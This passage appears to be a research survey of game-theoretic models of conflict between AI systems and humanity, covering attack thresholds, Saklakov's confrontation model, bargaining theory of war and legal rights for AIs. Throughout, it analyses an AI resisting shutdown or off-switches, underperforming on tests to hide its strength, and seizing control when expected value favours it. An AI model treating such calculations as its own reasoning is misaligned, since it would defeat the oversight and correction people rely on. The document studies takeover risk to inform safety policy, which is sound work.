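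Suppose an attack takes 30 days, and the second AI is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to defend itself. Its defence is ready on day 18, and both AIs survive. If the attack takes 6 days and the second AI is 60 days behind, the leader wins long before the second AI can act. The length of takeoff makes no difference in this model, because both AIs go through it.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards thinking that the leader would have time to win. They draw on cybersecurity research, where an attacker needs to find only one weakness that the defender has missed. If each side can find only one weakness, they will probably find different ones, and the attack will succeed. Defenders do better when both sides invest heavily, because they can then find and repair nearly every weakness. Using one set of illustrative guesses, they get at least a 92% chance that a single AI ends up on top, but this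 figure is no more reliable than the guesses. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, considers an outcome with several AIs more likely, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware limits how fast an AI can grow, and the gaps between competitors are narrow.

In a later version of the model, a leader that could win quickly still compares the expected values of attacking and holding back, as in Shulman's threshold. If failure carries no penalty, it should attack whenever it has any chance of success. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the leader to attack in most cases unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

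They also find that an AI is less inclined to attack if it is unsure whether it is ahead, or if it has many rivals. To end up alone, it has to beat every rival, and an AI with an 80% chance against each of five has only about a 33% chance of beating them all, if the contests are independent. It also faces five possible attackers, which gives it more reason to spend its time on defence.

In Sotala's scenario, rivals make an early attack more attractive because an AI remains vulnerable for as long as it waits. For Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, rivals make an early attack less attractive, because a threatened AI does better to build a defence than to strike. Once the defence is complete, no attack on that AI can succeed. So if good defences are possible, having many AIs could make each of them more cautious, and if not, it could start a scramble to attack first.

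The model leaves out bargaining and allows only one encounter between the AIs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also think it is a poor fit for conflicts between AIs and people, because humanity has no takeoff and does not lag behind an AI in the relevant sense, and because defeating humanity would probably look more like a conventional war than a successful hack.

### A formal model of confrontation

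Even without rivals, waiting is risky for an AI if people might shut it down in the meantime. Saklakov (2026) builds a model around this risk in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*.

The AI earns a reward r in every period in which it runs. While people are in control, they shut it down permanently with a fixed probability s in each period. (Saklakov calls this probability p, which here already means the chance of winning.) The AI can instead confront people and seize control. Doing so subtracts k from its reward once, and afterwards nobody can shut it down.

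A discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, measures the AI's patience. A reward in the next period is worth γ times as much to the AI as the same reward now. A reward 100 periods away is worth about 37% of an immediate one if γ is 0.99, and practically nothing if γ is 0.5.

Adding up the expected rewards over all future periods gives two totals:

Value of cooperating = r / (1 − γ(1 − s))

Value of confronting = γr / (1 − γ) − k

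Delta (Δ) is the second total minus the first, so it measures how much the AI would gain by confronting people. A higher shutdown risk raises delta by reducing the value of cooperating. More patience also raises delta if there is any shutdown risk, because the AI cares more about the distant future it might lose. The second total has an extra γ because the AI earns nothing in the period when it attacks.

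If the reward per period r is 1, the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the shutdown risk per period s is 0.01, cooperating is worth about 50 and confronting is worth 99 minus its cost. The AI will therefore confront people if the cost is less than about 49 periods' worth of reward. With γ at 0.9 and s at 0.1, that threshold is about 3.7. If the cost is zero, the AI confronts people whenever γ is above 1/(1 + √s), which is about 0.91 for a shutdown risk of 1%.

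Saklakov then lets people choose between trusting the AI and pre-emptively shutting it down, while the AI chooses between cooperating and fighting. Both sides do well if people trust and the AI cooperates. People do worst if they trust an AI that fights. If they shut down an AI that would have cooperated, they are safe but lose its benefits. Saklakov concludes that peace can be an equilibrium if delta is negative, but not if it is zero or positive, because the AI then has nothing to lose by fighting. People foresee this and try to shut the AI down, and conflict follows.

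### Does the result hold?

The algebra behind delta is correct, but the conclusion about peace is too strong in some places and too weak in others.

When delta is exactly zero, the AI gains nothing by switching from cooperating to fighting, and people gain nothing by shutting down an AI that cooperates. Peace is therefore still an equilibrium, though a fragile one, and it stops being an equilibrium only when delta is above zero. Even a negative delta doesn't guarantee peace. If each side expects the other to attack, and the AI would rather resist than let people shut it down, both will attack even though both would have preferred peace.

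Saklakov also says that a misaligned AI will almost always have a positive delta. The claim relies on work by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who proved that for most possible goals, the best plan in many settings avoids shutdown. But an AI may want to avoid shutdown without being willing to sacrifice everything else to avoid it. Saklakov's own figures include misaligned AIs that would keep the peace because they are impatient or because they would lose too much by fighting.

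A more serious problem is that the shutdown risk in the model stays the same whatever people choose. If trusting the AI meant never shutting it down, s would be zero and delta would be −r − k, which is always negative. Even a very patient and thoroughly misaligned AI would then prefer to cooperate, and peace would be an equilibrium. The pessimistic result requires that people might shut down the AI even if they trust it. That is plausible enough, since companies retire models that have done nothing wrong. But it means that the risk of shutdown causes conflict in the model as much as the AI's goals do.

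Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, so the AI effectively has a decisive strategic advantage when it chooses. The model therefore doesn't cover an AI that might lose. A chance of failure is easy to add. If the AI wins with probability p and otherwise gets nothing, and fighting doesn't reduce its payoff in any other way, it should attack when p is greater than the value of cooperating divided by the value of a guaranteed takeover. This is Shulman's threshold with L set to zero.

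| Discount factor (γ) | Shutdown risk per period (s) | Value of cooperating | Value of a certain takeover | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 5.3 | 9 | 58% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.3 | 99 | 51% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 91.0 | 99 | 92% |
| 0.999 | 1% | 91.0 | 999 | 9% |

If the shutdown risk falls from 1% to 0.1%, the AI needs a 92% chance of winning to attack, up from 51%. Greater patience lowers the threshold, and an AI with a discount factor of 0.999 would attack with a 9% chance of winning. These figures suggest that people should keep the ability to shut an AI down, because it makes a takeover less likely to succeed, but should use it sparingly. This advice is uncomfortable if they have good reason to think the AI is misaligned.

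In the model, the AI also attacks either immediately or never, because its chance of success never changes. Saklakov acknowledges that an AI whose chances improved with time might have reason to wait. The result about peace also assumes that both sides know delta. People may have no practical way to work out delta for a complex AI, so they might attack one that would have kept the peace.

### Would a trained AI reason like this?

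All these models assume that the AI maximises expected value. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a related "preferentist" assumption behind much research on avoiding takeover, namely that preferences adequately capture what an AI is optimising for and that rationality is closely tied to satisfying them. Training may not give a model such preferences. *Risk-Averse AIs* accepts that exact maximisation is generally too hard to compute, and that a real AI's preferences may be messy and vary with context.

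The threshold is a useful guide even if an AI doesn't follow it exactly, as long as the AI is more willing to attack when its odds improve and less willing when peace is worth more. It is much less useful for an AI whose behaviour hardly depends on the odds. A model that had learned never to harm people might hold back with a 99% chance of winning, while another might attack with no chance of winning because it was imitating a rebellious machine from science fiction. Offering either model a better peace would make little difference to whether it attacked.

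An AI could also misjudge its chances. It decides based on the probability it believes, so an AI with a threshold of 0.95 will attack if it wrongly thinks it has a 97% chance of winning. Making peace more valuable helps here too, because it raises the threshold, so the AI would have to make a larger mistake to attack. Uncertainty also helps. *Risk-Averse AIs* points out that an apparent opportunity to take over might be a test, or that people might be watching.

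The danger of overconfidence grows with the number of AIs, since only one of them has to make the mistake. If each of 1,000 AIs had an independent 0.1% chance of badly overestimating its odds of winning, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did so. Copies of the same model would not be independent and might all make the same mistake. An overconfident AI would probably lose, but its attack could still kill millions of people if it had a major strategic advantage.

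## The bargaining model of war between AI and humanity

The attack threshold is based on a fixed value of peace, but people could offer an AI more to keep the peace, and the AI could demand more by threatening to fight. Political scientists have long studied this kind of bargaining between states. They start by asking why wars happen even though war destroys some of what both sides want, and both would do better to settle in advance on what the war would probably give them.

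Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates the puzzle with two people dividing $100. They keep the money if they can agree on a split. Otherwise, each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with a 50% chance of winning it. Fighting is worth an average of $30 to each person (half of $100, minus $20), so neither should accept less. But any split that gives each person between $30 and $70 leaves both better off than fighting.

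### The bargaining range

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, puts the same idea in terms of two numbers. Sides A and B contest a pot of resources of size 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p, the winner takes everything, and the fighting destroys a share d of the pot. The expected values of war are:

A: p(1 − d)

B: (1 − p)(1 − d)

Let x be A's share in a peaceful deal. A will accept any x of at least p(1 − d). B gets 1 − x and will accept if that is at least (1 − p)(1 − d), so x can be at most 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). The deals that both sides prefer to war lie between these two limits, in the bargaining range. The upper limit equals p(1 − d) + d, so the range is always d wide, which is the share that war would have destroyed.

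If p is 0.5 and d is 0.2, each side expects 0.4 from a war, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.8, the range shifts to between 0.64 and 0.84, which is just as wide. A stronger side gets a better deal, but an imbalance of power does not by itself cause a war.

Goldstein (2025) applies this model to humanity and AIs of roughly human-level power. (The paper misprints the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), which would shrink the range in the first example to a single point.) Goldstein presents the paper as the first careful analysis of whether the two will go to war. However, Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, had already argued that writers on AI risk were neglecting the possibility that an AI would see people as a threat and deliberately try to eliminate them.

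If a range of good deals always exists, war happens only when something stops the two sides from reaching or keeping one. Goldstein thinks three obstacles are especially likely between AIs and people: disagreement about who would win, shifts in power, and a lack of natural limits on the fighting.

### When one side is sure to win

Fearon's version of the model gives each side its own cost of war, cA and cB, measured as shares of the pot. This makes the effect of a decisive strategic advantage easier to see. The range runs from p − cA to p + cB, bounded by 0 and 1. B can therefore get at most 1 − p + cA, which is its chance of winning plus the cost it can inflict on A.

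Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of winning a war against humanity, but people could damage its data centres enough that its losses would equal 30% of the value in dispute. The AI could then expect a net 60% from fighting, so people could hope for as much as 40% in a settlement. If the AI were certain to win without losses, they could hope for nothing. As the AI's advantage grows, the share people are guaranteed falls to zero even sooner, because it equals what they could expect from fighting minus their own losses. Those losses give people no leverage, and the prospect of a devastating war lets the AI demand more.

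In the model's terms, an AI has a decisive strategic advantage only when its probability of winning, p, is close to 1 and its own cost of war is close to 0. An AI that was certain to win, but would lose a fifth of what it wanted by fighting, would still do better to leave people slightly less than a fifth than to fight. Goldstein sets the extreme case aside, remarking that such models do not apply to people who step on ant-hills.

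Both sides could willingly accept a peaceful, efficient agreement within the bargaining range that still left people worse off than if nobody had built the AI. Mohseni (2026) points out in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that bargaining guarantees people only what they would have if bargaining failed. If an AI could take their land, energy and materials, that might be much less than they had before AI existed.

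In Mohseni's model, if AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, people need only a tenth of them to be as well off as before. But an AI that doesn't care about people and needs nothing from them will agree to give them more than that tenth only if they could destroy more than a tenth of what it could produce with all the resources. Destroying that fraction gets harder as AI improves, because the same amount of damage becomes a smaller fraction of its output. Mohseni assumes, but doesn't prove, that people's leverage will shrink like this. It might not if their ability to do damage grew as fast as the AI's output.

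### Disagreement about who would win

So far both sides have agreed on p. Suppose instead that A puts its own chance of winning at a, while B puts A's chance at b. A will demand at least a(1 − d), and B will concede at most b(1 − d) + d. No deal can satisfy both of them if

a − b > d / (1 − d).

If war would destroy 20% of the pot, the two sides fight when the AI's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds people's estimate of that chance by more than 25 percentage points. An AI that puts its chance at 70% will demand at least 56% of the pot. People who put the AI's chance at 40% will concede at most 52%, so the two sides fight. If people instead put the AI's chance at 50%, they would concede up to 60%, and a deal would be possible.

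The more a war would destroy, the more the two sides must disagree about their odds of winning before that disagreement causes a war. If war would destroy only 5% of what they are fighting over, a disagreement of just over five percentage points is enough. If it would destroy half, no disagreement about the odds can rule out a deal. Such disagreements are therefore most dangerous when both sides expect a war to destroy little.

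Goldstein gives many reasons to expect poor estimates. Nobody knows how to convert a score on an AI benchmark into a chance of winning a war. There has never been a war between AIs and people. Such a war would involve unfamiliar weapons, and some familiar ones, such as nerve gas, would not damage a data centre. Developers have little insight into how an AI will pursue its goals, and an AI that behaves predictably in tests may behave differently elsewhere.

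These are reasons for both sides to be uncertain, but two uncertain sides can still agree on the odds. Goldstein accepts this and adds that AIs and people may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Many people may also assume that AI will always be a docile tool, and so put their own chance of winning at 100%. With d at 0.2, they would concede no more than 0.2, and any AI that put its own chance above 25% would prefer to fight.

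Fearon argues that disagreement still does not fully explain war, because the two sides could share what they know and find a deal that both prefer to fighting. But each side also wants a good deal, which gives it a reason to exaggerate its strength, and revealing a military plan can ruin it. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. However, the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining the plan of attack would have made it less likely to work.

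An AI could face the same difficulty. If it shut down a power grid for a minute to prove that it could, engineers would look for the flaw and fix it.

*Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström 2024), a survey of the formal theory, distinguishes two kinds of secret. If each side hides only how much it minds the costs of fighting, a mediator can propose dividing the disputed resources in proportion to military strength, and both sides will accept. If they hide their military strength, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. A strong side has to get a larger share, so a weak side will pretend to be strong unless pretending carries some risk of war.

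Private information between AIs and people would mostly be of the second kind. People have one advantage that states lack, because developers can test an AI in thousands of situations before it has any power. But an AI waiting for a better moment to attack would have a reason to do badly on those tests. It would then look weaker than it was, and that kind of mistake leads people to offer too little.

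These arguments do not predict a particular war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a single war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Goldstein's reasons for expecting poor estimates can at most show that war between AI and humanity is more likely than war between two familiar states.

### Shifts in power

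The second obstacle can cause a war even if the two sides agree about everything. Suppose humanity and an AI face each other in two rounds, with a new pot of size 1 in each. In the first round, they can divide the pot peacefully and bargain again in the second, or they can fight, in which case the winner keeps both pots. War destroys 20% of each pot. Humans have a 70% chance of winning a war in the first round, so fighting then is worth 2 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.12 to them.

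If humans keep the peace, the most the AI can offer them in the first round is the whole pot, worth 1. In the second round the AI is stronger. If it then concedes only what humans could expect from fighting, they get 0.8p, where p is now their chance of winning in that round. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.8p to them. If p is below 0.15, that is less than the 1.12 they can expect from attacking immediately, so they do better by attacking.

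The AI's expected future advantage is enough to cause this war, even though neither side has a decisive advantage when it begins. Humans have a 30% chance of defeat and would lose a fifth of the resources even if they won.

Both sides would prefer a deal to war. Suppose humans' chance of winning will fall to 5%. The AI could offer them the whole first pot and 0.2 of the second. Humans would get 1.2 instead of the 1.12 they could expect from war, and the AI would get 0.8 instead of 0.48. But in the second round, humans could expect only 0.04 from fighting, so the AI could offer them 0.04 and keep the rest. Humans can foresee this, so they don't accept the promise. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes the same problem between states. Both would like the rising side to guarantee restraint, but both know that the guarantee will be worthless once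 that side is dominant.

Fearon observes that in a preventive war of this kind, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. Humans could therefore start such a war without fearing a later attack. Even an AI that planned never to use violence could provoke one if people expected it to demand very harsh terms.

The result depends on who sets the terms in the second round. If humans could hold out for the best deal the AI would accept, they would get an extra 0.2. Peace could then be worth at least 1.2 to them, and they would have no reason to attack, however weak they were about to become. Assuming the AI will concede only the bare minimum is pessimistic, but it seems reasonable if the AI can negotiate quickly and patiently and has a good idea of what people will settle for.

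In Powell's version, the rounds continue indefinitely and the declining side makes the offers. If both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining side attacks when its chance of winning will fall by more than d / (1 − d) from one round to the next, which is again 0.25 when d is 0.2. A smaller drop is enough here than in the two-round example because much more of the future is at stake. A fall of 40 percentage points would cause a war if it happened in a single round, but not if it were spread evenly over ten, because the two sides could adjust the division as they went.

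This makes sudden improvements in AI the most dangerous kind. Goldstein expects AI's power to grow for three reasons. Models get predictably better with more data and computing power, they sometimes gain abilities abruptly as they get larger, and AIs will increasingly help build better AIs. The last two could produce a large shift before anyone had time to renegotiate.

AIs differ from rival states in that people build the AIs whose growth they fear, and could decline to train the next model. Germany in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power but could do little about it short of war. An AI might even welcome a limit, since Fearon notes that a rising side can have a reason to restrain its own growth if that averts an attack. In the two-round example, an AI that kept its later chance of winning to 85% would remove humans' reason for war. Even if it gave up the whole first pot, it would get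 0.88, compared with the 0.48 it could expect from fighting. But it would have to convince people that the limit was real, and people would have to trust one another not to build a stronger AI.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers the equivalent problem for a state, asking how the United States could reassure adversaries who expect it to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI. It finds that credible restraint is difficult if adversaries are sure the US will gain the advantage and abuse it, and more promising if they are uncertain.

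This mechanism may not be enough to explain a war by itself. Fearon thinks that fear of Russia made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, but he finds it hard to argue that this fear caused the war without other factors, such as German leaders misjudging what their opponents would do.

### Striking first and standing guard

An advantage from striking first can eliminate the bargaining range in a similar way. Suppose two equally matched sides each have a 62.5% chance of winning if they attack first, and a 37.5% chance if the other side does. With d at 0.2, each can expect 0.5 from a surprise attack (0.625 × 0.8), so only an even split can prevent an attack. If the advantage is any larger, no split can prevent one, because each side would need more than half to hold back, even though both would prefer a peaceful even split to war.

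Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages between states have often been large enough to rule out every peaceful deal. European leaders in 1914 had extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks these advantages more often make other problems worse by leaving fewer deals that could hold. Striking first might matter more in a conflict with an AI. A cyberattack that relies on an unknown flaw works only until somebody finds the flaw, so an AI planning one would lose much of its advantage by waiting.

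Powell describes another cause of war, which Goldstein does not discuss: the expense of staying ready to fight even if nobody ever attacks. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. In Powell's model, if both sides are very patient, at least one prefers war when the fighting would destroy less than they are jointly spending on defence. If people had to devote 15% of the world's resources to monitoring and containing AIs, and AIs spent 10% on protecting themselves, at least one side could prefer a war that would destroy 20%. An arrangement that kept AIs in check at enormous expense could therefore be less stable than it looked.

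### Off-switches and self-improvement

Some disputes are over things that would give one side more power. In 1939 Stalin wanted Finland to cede a few tiny islands that he apparently thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they feared he would use the islands to press for more. A damaging war followed, which according to Fearon both sides had clearly wanted to avoid.

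Goldstein expects two disputes of this kind between AIs and people. The first is over self-improvement, which an AI will want and people may want to stop. The second is over an off-switch, which people will want and an AI may resist. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, since allowing an AI to improve even a little also makes it a little more powerful. An off-switch raises the same problem in reverse, because an AI that accepts one becomes weaker and has less to bargain with afterwards.

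Powell's account of later work by Fearon suggests that this is too pessimistic. If each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly, the two sides never fight. One side takes a little more each time, as much as the other will accept without fighting. War requires a concession that causes a jump in power, as giving up a mountain pass might. If the side demanding the concession also sets the terms, a jump of any size can be enough to cause war when both sides are very patient. If the other side sets the terms, Powell finds that the jump must be at least d / (1 − d), which is again 0.25 when d is 0.2.

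People could grant self-improvement in small steps, for example by allowing an AI slightly more computing power each year. An off-switch could also be limited, so that it covered only some of an AI's computers or worked only if two separate authorities agreed to use it. The greater difficulty is that neither side may know how much a given step will change the odds of winning a war. An extra 10% of computing power might make little difference, or it might give the AI an unforeseen ability. Even if small concessions keep the peace, they can add up to a bad outcome for the side that keeps making them.

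People and AI might be able to avoid the dispute over the off-switch altogether. Saklakov cites a 2017 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which found that a rational AI will disable its off-switch unless uncertainty or some other incentive makes it prefer to leave the switch alone. An AI that wanted to do what people wanted, but wasn't sure what that was, could treat their decision to switch it off as evidence that it was making a mistake. This would not work for an AI that knew exactly what it wanted and whose goals differed from people's, which is the kind of AI people would need to bargain with.

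### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein's third cause is mainly about how far a war spreads once it has begun. In a limited war, each side fights for a better settlement and spares some of what the other values. In a total war, each tries to incapacitate the other completely. Goldstein gives these payoffs to one side, and the other side's are the same:

| | Other side fights a limited war | Other side fights a total war |
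|---|---|---|
| Fight a limited war | 0.4 | 0 |
| Fight a total war | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Mutual restraint is the best outcome for both sides, worth 0.4 to each, and the worst is to show restraint against an opponent who wages total war, which is worth 0. If q is the probability that the other side will hold back, restraint is worth 0.4q and total war is worth 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q). Restraint is therefore the better choice only if a side is more than 50% confident that the other will hold back too.

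The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people often coordinate without talking by choosing whatever option stands out, which he called a focal point. When people try to pick the same positive number as each other, they tend to choose 1. Armies have stopped at rivers, coastlines and parallels of latitude, and have fought without nuclear weapons or gas, because each side could recognise these limits and expected the other to recognise them too.

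Many of these limits depend on the two sides being alike. A government that spares enemy cities can hope that the enemy will spare its own. Goldstein points out that AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory, so people would have nothing equivalent to spare. Any AI system might take part in the fighting. Data centres may be inside human cities, where attacking them would also kill people nearby. Geneva Convention rules on prisoners would matter little to an AI that had saved a copy of itself elsewhere.

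Fearon and Powell are sceptical that coordination problems of this kind explain why wars start. If both sides prefer restraint and the only difficulty is knowing what the other will do, Fearon thinks they should be able to solve it by talking. This objection is weaker during a war, when each side has reason to think the other is lying. It also assumes that both sides prefer mutual restraint. Baliga and Sjöström describe how a small chance of facing an opponent who will attack regardless can spread fear. The most nervous people attack as a precaution, which gives slightly less nervous people a reason to do the same, and so on until everybody may attack.

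The table shows how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an AI will always wage total war. For q to reach 0.5, people would have to be about 71% confident that any other kind of AI would hold back. If the 30% chance were 50% instead, they would need complete confidence, and if it were any higher, they would never show restraint. Talking would not help much, because an AI that intended total war would also promise restraint.

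### Goldstein's remedies

Goldstein suggests remedies for each cause. To reduce disagreement about the odds, people could develop better tests of militarily relevant abilities, study how AIs work internally, run war games and design AIs that weigh evidence as people do. With d at 0.2, the two sides would avoid this kind of war if their estimates of the odds were within 25 percentage points of each other.

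To avoid dangerous shifts in power, Goldstein would limit how fast AI's abilities grow and prevent AIs from improving other AIs. These limits are probably the most useful of the proposals, because they work even if an AI's promises cannot be trusted. They also give the other remedies more time to take effect. But companies and governments have strong reasons to evade them.

People could create focal points by making AIs more like humans. They could separate civilian AIs from military ones, give AIs physical bodies, or give them their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, with a border for both sides to respect. Goldstein also adapts to AI the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal that nuclear powers publish "price lists" for attacks. Each human city might be matched with a computer cluster that people would destroy if AIs attacked the city.

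Some of these remedies could make the other problems worse. An AI state in Antarctica would have a clear border, but it would also be a secure base for building computers and robots beyond human supervision. That might be the kind of sudden jump in power that makes people attack first. Giving AIs territory would be safest while they were still too weak to use it well, but they would probably be stronger than that by the time a border was needed to limit a war.

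Goldstein would also make it harder for AIs to act together by building them with different architectures and encouraging each to identify with an existing country. States could promise to intervene if AIs tried to seize power in a weak state. These measures would reduce AIs' chance of winning. But no one would then be able to make and enforce a deal on behalf of all AIs, so the measures are hard to combine with remedies that rely on negotiated limits.

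Because democracies almost never fight each other, another proposal is to let AIs become citizens of existing democracies or form a democratic state of their own. The evidence for this "democratic peace" comes entirely from human countries, where voters suffer the effects of war and can't copy themselves. If an AI could make a million copies of itself overnight, it would be hard to decide who should get a vote. Goldstein also recommends trade with AIs, which would give both sides more to lose by fighting.

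### Are there two sides?

The model has one player called humanity and another called AI. Critics object that neither is likely to act as a single party.

Goldstein replies that AIs need only enough coordination to challenge human states. They might begin by going on strike against the companies that use them, then pool money for research, hold votes online, and eventually pay for forces to protect themselves. They could also fight without a government. Most wars today are civil wars, and scattered groups of AIs might act like guerrillas within a state too weak to stop them. For Goldstein, the structure of the conflict matters more than whether the AI side is one system, many copies or a coalition.

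Many AIs can do a lot of damage without agreeing on anything, but a peace agreement requires each side to restrain its own members. If one group of AIs signs and another ignores the agreement, people have little reason to keep their own promises. Humans would also struggle to act as a single party. A treaty between AIs and the United States would not bind China, and some governments might prefer to ally with AIs against their human rivals.

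Divisions within one side can also cause a war that would be bad for that side as a whole. Powell models a government that is more likely to stay in power if it fights and wins than if it makes a deal. Suppose its chance of keeping power is 50% after a deal and 90% after a victory, and it gets nothing if it loses power. The country has a 50% chance of winning, and war would destroy 10% of what the two sides are dividing. The best deal its opponent would accept gives the country 0.55 of the total. The government has only a 50% chance of staying in power to enjoy that, so the deal is worth 0.275 to it. War is worth 0.405 (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9), so the government fights, even though the country as a whole can expect only 0.45 from war. Goldstein has a similar worry that if AIs put many people out of work, leaders might find it convenient to blame them and start a war to distract voters.

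The other objection is that a dangerous AI might be more like a hurricane than a rival government, because people can prepare for a hurricane but cannot bargain with it. Mohseni answers that bargaining theory does not require the parties to talk or to have any particular inner life. Each must act as if it had preferences and be able to affect how well the other does. A wolf that avoids a farm because of the dogs meets these conditions, and so would an AI that attacked less when attacking became riskier.

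Powell shows that a deal is possible in principle even when one side, such as an AI, wants something indivisible. Suppose only one side can control a particular network, and each has a 50% chance of winning a war over it that would destroy 20% of its value. Each side can expect 40% of the network's original value from fighting and 50% from tossing a coin, so both should prefer the coin toss. But the loser of the toss might refuse to hand over the network and fight for it anyway. The two sides would need some way to make the loser comply, which is the same commitment problem that arises when power shifts.

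The objection does succeed against an AI whose behaviour hardly depends on what people offer or threaten. Such an AI has no minimum acceptable share, so there is no bargaining range, and people would have to make sure they could contain it. They might not know which kind of AI they were facing until they had made it an offer.

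## Trade and legal rights when neither side can dominate

No court could enforce a peace agreement between an AI and humanity, even if both would gain from it. Salib and Goldstein think ordinary commerce could make peace possible without such an agreement. If the law let AIs make small, enforceable deals with people, each side would have a reason to keep the peace, because war would end the trade.

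### The attack-or-ignore game

Their argument starts from current law, under which an AI is property that its owner may retrain or delete with the backing of the police and courts. Companies have good reason to do this even when an AI is only partly misaligned, because an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less than a replacement with 80% overlap. The AI can therefore expect its owner to shut it down or change its goals, either of which would stop it from getting what it wants. The company keeps most of the benefit of a shutdown, but everyone shares the risk that the AI will fight back.

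Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which humans and an AI each choose between attacking and ignoring the other. A human attack could be a shutdown, retraining or total control. An AI attack is anything that would permanently stop people from pursuing their goals. In each cell, the AI's payoff comes first:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
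| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. If humans ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by holding back. Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual attack is its only equilibrium.

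The order of the payoffs matters more than their size. The game assumes that a successful attacker gains resources, that fighting destroys some of them, that attacking is better than being attacked, and that attacks by both sides destroy more than an attack by one. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit, but choose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

### Why a right not to be harmed falls short

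One remedy is a law against deleting an AI or changing its goals without its consent. Owners could still make it work for them around the clock. In Salib and Goldstein's version of this game, humans either exploit the AI or ignore it, and the AI either attacks or obeys. Under this law, an obedient AI that humans exploit gets 1,500 instead of nothing, while humans get 3,500 instead of 5,000. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get by attacking, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by ignoring the AI.

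This peace has an odd feature. If people became kinder and stopped exploiting the AI, it would do better by attacking them.

It also depends on the prize for attacking a passive opponent being large enough to share. The AI must get more than 1,000 and humans must keep more than 3,000, so the prize must exceed 4,000. If the prize is 3,999, the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no right of this kind can prevent conflict.

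The AI would also have reason to doubt that the right would last. Humans must give something up to protect it, so they might repeal the protection if they had to give up more or began to fear the AI's growing power. If the AI expects this, it has the same incentives as in the original game. People might still have moral reasons to grant the right, for example if AIs can suffer, but granting it would not reliably make humans safer.

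### What contracts change

A trade can make both sides better off. If a seller has something worth 1 to her and 6 to a buyer, and they trade at a price of 3, she ends up with 3 instead of 1 and the buyer gains 3. But if she delivers first, the buyer can refuse to pay, and if the buyer pays first, she can keep both the money and the goods. Without enforcement, neither wants to go first. A court that makes cheaters pay removes the incentive to cheat.

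Courts could enforce an AI's promise to design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, but they could not enforce a promise not to overthrow humanity, because if the AI broke that promise there might be no courts left.

Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AIs three kinds of rights that nearly every legal system already gives to corporations. Contract rights would let AIs make binding deals. Property rights would let them keep the proceeds. Tort rights, which let a victim sue over injury or damage, would stop people from using threats to dictate terms. In Portugal, inquisitors targeted rich Jewish merchants to extort their wealth with the threat of an inquisition, and foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with the Portuguese. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs rights to privacy, to copy themselves freely or to improve themselves, and they take no firm position on voting.

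In their model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, and the two can keep making deals until one attacks. After 1,667 deals, each has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have won by attacking a passive opponent.

Salib and Goldstein leave out impatience, saying that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed. But if each deal is worth 0.1% less to the AI than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, less than the 5,000 the AI would gain by attacking. The total is 3/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so γ must be above 0.9994 for trade to beat an attack. This is less demanding than it sounds, because an AI could make thousands of deals a day. If a year of trade were worth 500, the AI would hold back as long as it discounted each year by less than 10% relative to the one before. A more serious problem is that the model keeps the gain from attacking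 fixed at 5,000, even though trade would make people richer and so give the AI more to take.

Mutual attack remains an equilibrium even when trade is possible, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. If peaceful trade is worth 5,001 in total, a side should trade only if it is at least 99.9% confident that the other will too. That threshold falls to 50% if trade is worth 6,000, and to about 17% if it is worth 10,000. Salib and Goldstein expect the value of trade to be far above the minimum, and think the law could provide some of the confidence needed. Giving rights to AIs too weak to demand them would be more convincing than a promise, because the government would be giving up the chance to exploit them.

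There is some evidence that trade promotes peace between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had historically traded. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Both studies involve only humans, so their findings may not apply to AIs, which could copy themselves and would not depend on humans for food.

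### What people could sell

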